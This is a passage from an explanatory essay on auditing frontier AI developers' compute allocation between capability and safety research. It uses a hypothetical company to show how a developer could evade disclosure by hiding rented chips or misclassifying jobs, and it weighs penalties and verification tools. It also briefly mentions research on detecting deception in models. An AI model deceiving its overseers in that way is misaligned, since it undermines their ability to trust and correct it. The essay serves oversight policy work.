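The sample would therefore almost certainly include one. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which could be difficult from Larkfield's description alone, and would need to read the code and talk to the researchers.

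### Trade secrets

A full log of research jobs would be one of the most valuable documents a developer owned. It would show which experiments the developer had tried, what data it had used, and which experiments it had repeated at a larger scale. Competitors would learn much less from the published compute shares, and the sample of project descriptions would leave out capability research. Under the plan, only the developer and its auditor would therefore see most of the sensitive material.

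METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, and METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. An auditor of compute allocation could have the same trouble explaining why it accepted a disputed classification. Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

Outsiders could check a classification without seeing the whole log. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's September figures, writes that verification would require the company to publish its definitions along with its numbers, and someone outside to rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs. This would reveal careless or biased sorting if the log entries were accurate.

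### Compute the auditor doesn't know about

An allocation audit can be correct about every job in the log and still give the wrong answer if some of the company's compute is missing. Suppose Larkfield reports that 20% of its compute goes to capability work, but has also arranged to use chips belonging to another company, equal to a tenth of its declared total. If it uses all of these for capability research, the true share is

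(20 + 10) ÷ 110 ≈ 27%.

Larsen and Dean worry particularly about outside compute and misclassified research, because a company could exploit either without telling an obvious lie. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is not exploiting either one. Executives would then have to make a false statement to hide such work, and might investigate their own staff before signing.

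How much disclosure helps depends on the penalty. Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, because a large developer can be sued for breaking it. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips. Larsen and Dean would move the disclosures as soon as possible to documents that carry serious liability, such as financial reports to investors. Even serious liability would not deter a group of employees who were hiding work from their own management.

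For companies that rent their chips, the compute provider's bills are the best outside check on a company's total compute. Public estimates are a rougher check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute each leading developer uses, including rented capacity. An estimate with a range as wide as Google DeepMind's might reveal that a company hid half its chips, but not that it hid a tenth.

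The technical tools for verifying what AI chips are doing are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer says he is not an expert. For now, the auditor has to rely on the developer's own logs, software that the developer runs, and answers from the developer's staff.

### What a safety share can't measure

A regulator would learn more from a verified disclosure than from any other form of compute monitoring. A cloud firm's records might show that Larkfield had used 30 million chip-hours in a month, and a classifier could estimate how many of them were for training. Only an audit inside Larkfield could establish that 6 million went to making models more capable and 3 million to safety research. The auditor would need access to Larkfield's code, datasets and researchers, so the regulator would no longer be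 overseeing the company from outside.

The auditor would still not know whether the safety research was any good. Larkfield could spend 11% of its compute on a badly designed study that produced nothing useful, and its disclosure would look the same as that of a company that had learned to detect deception in its models. If Larkfield's researchers found a way to run the same safety tests with half the compute, the company could report a smaller share for safety and look worse.

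Economic models of reallocation have to assume how much safety research reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that risk to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the risk under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The risk falls in the model because safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI less dangerous. An auditor could confirm that a real company had moved the compute, but not that the research had reduced the risk by a similar amount.

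Publishing the research, as the August proposal would require, would let other scientists judge its quality. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes limits on compute as easy to measure but fairly easy to game. It proposes adding limits on how fast capabilities may rise, as well as safety gates, which are standards that a company must meet before developing AI further. Whoever operated the gates would have to examine the models.
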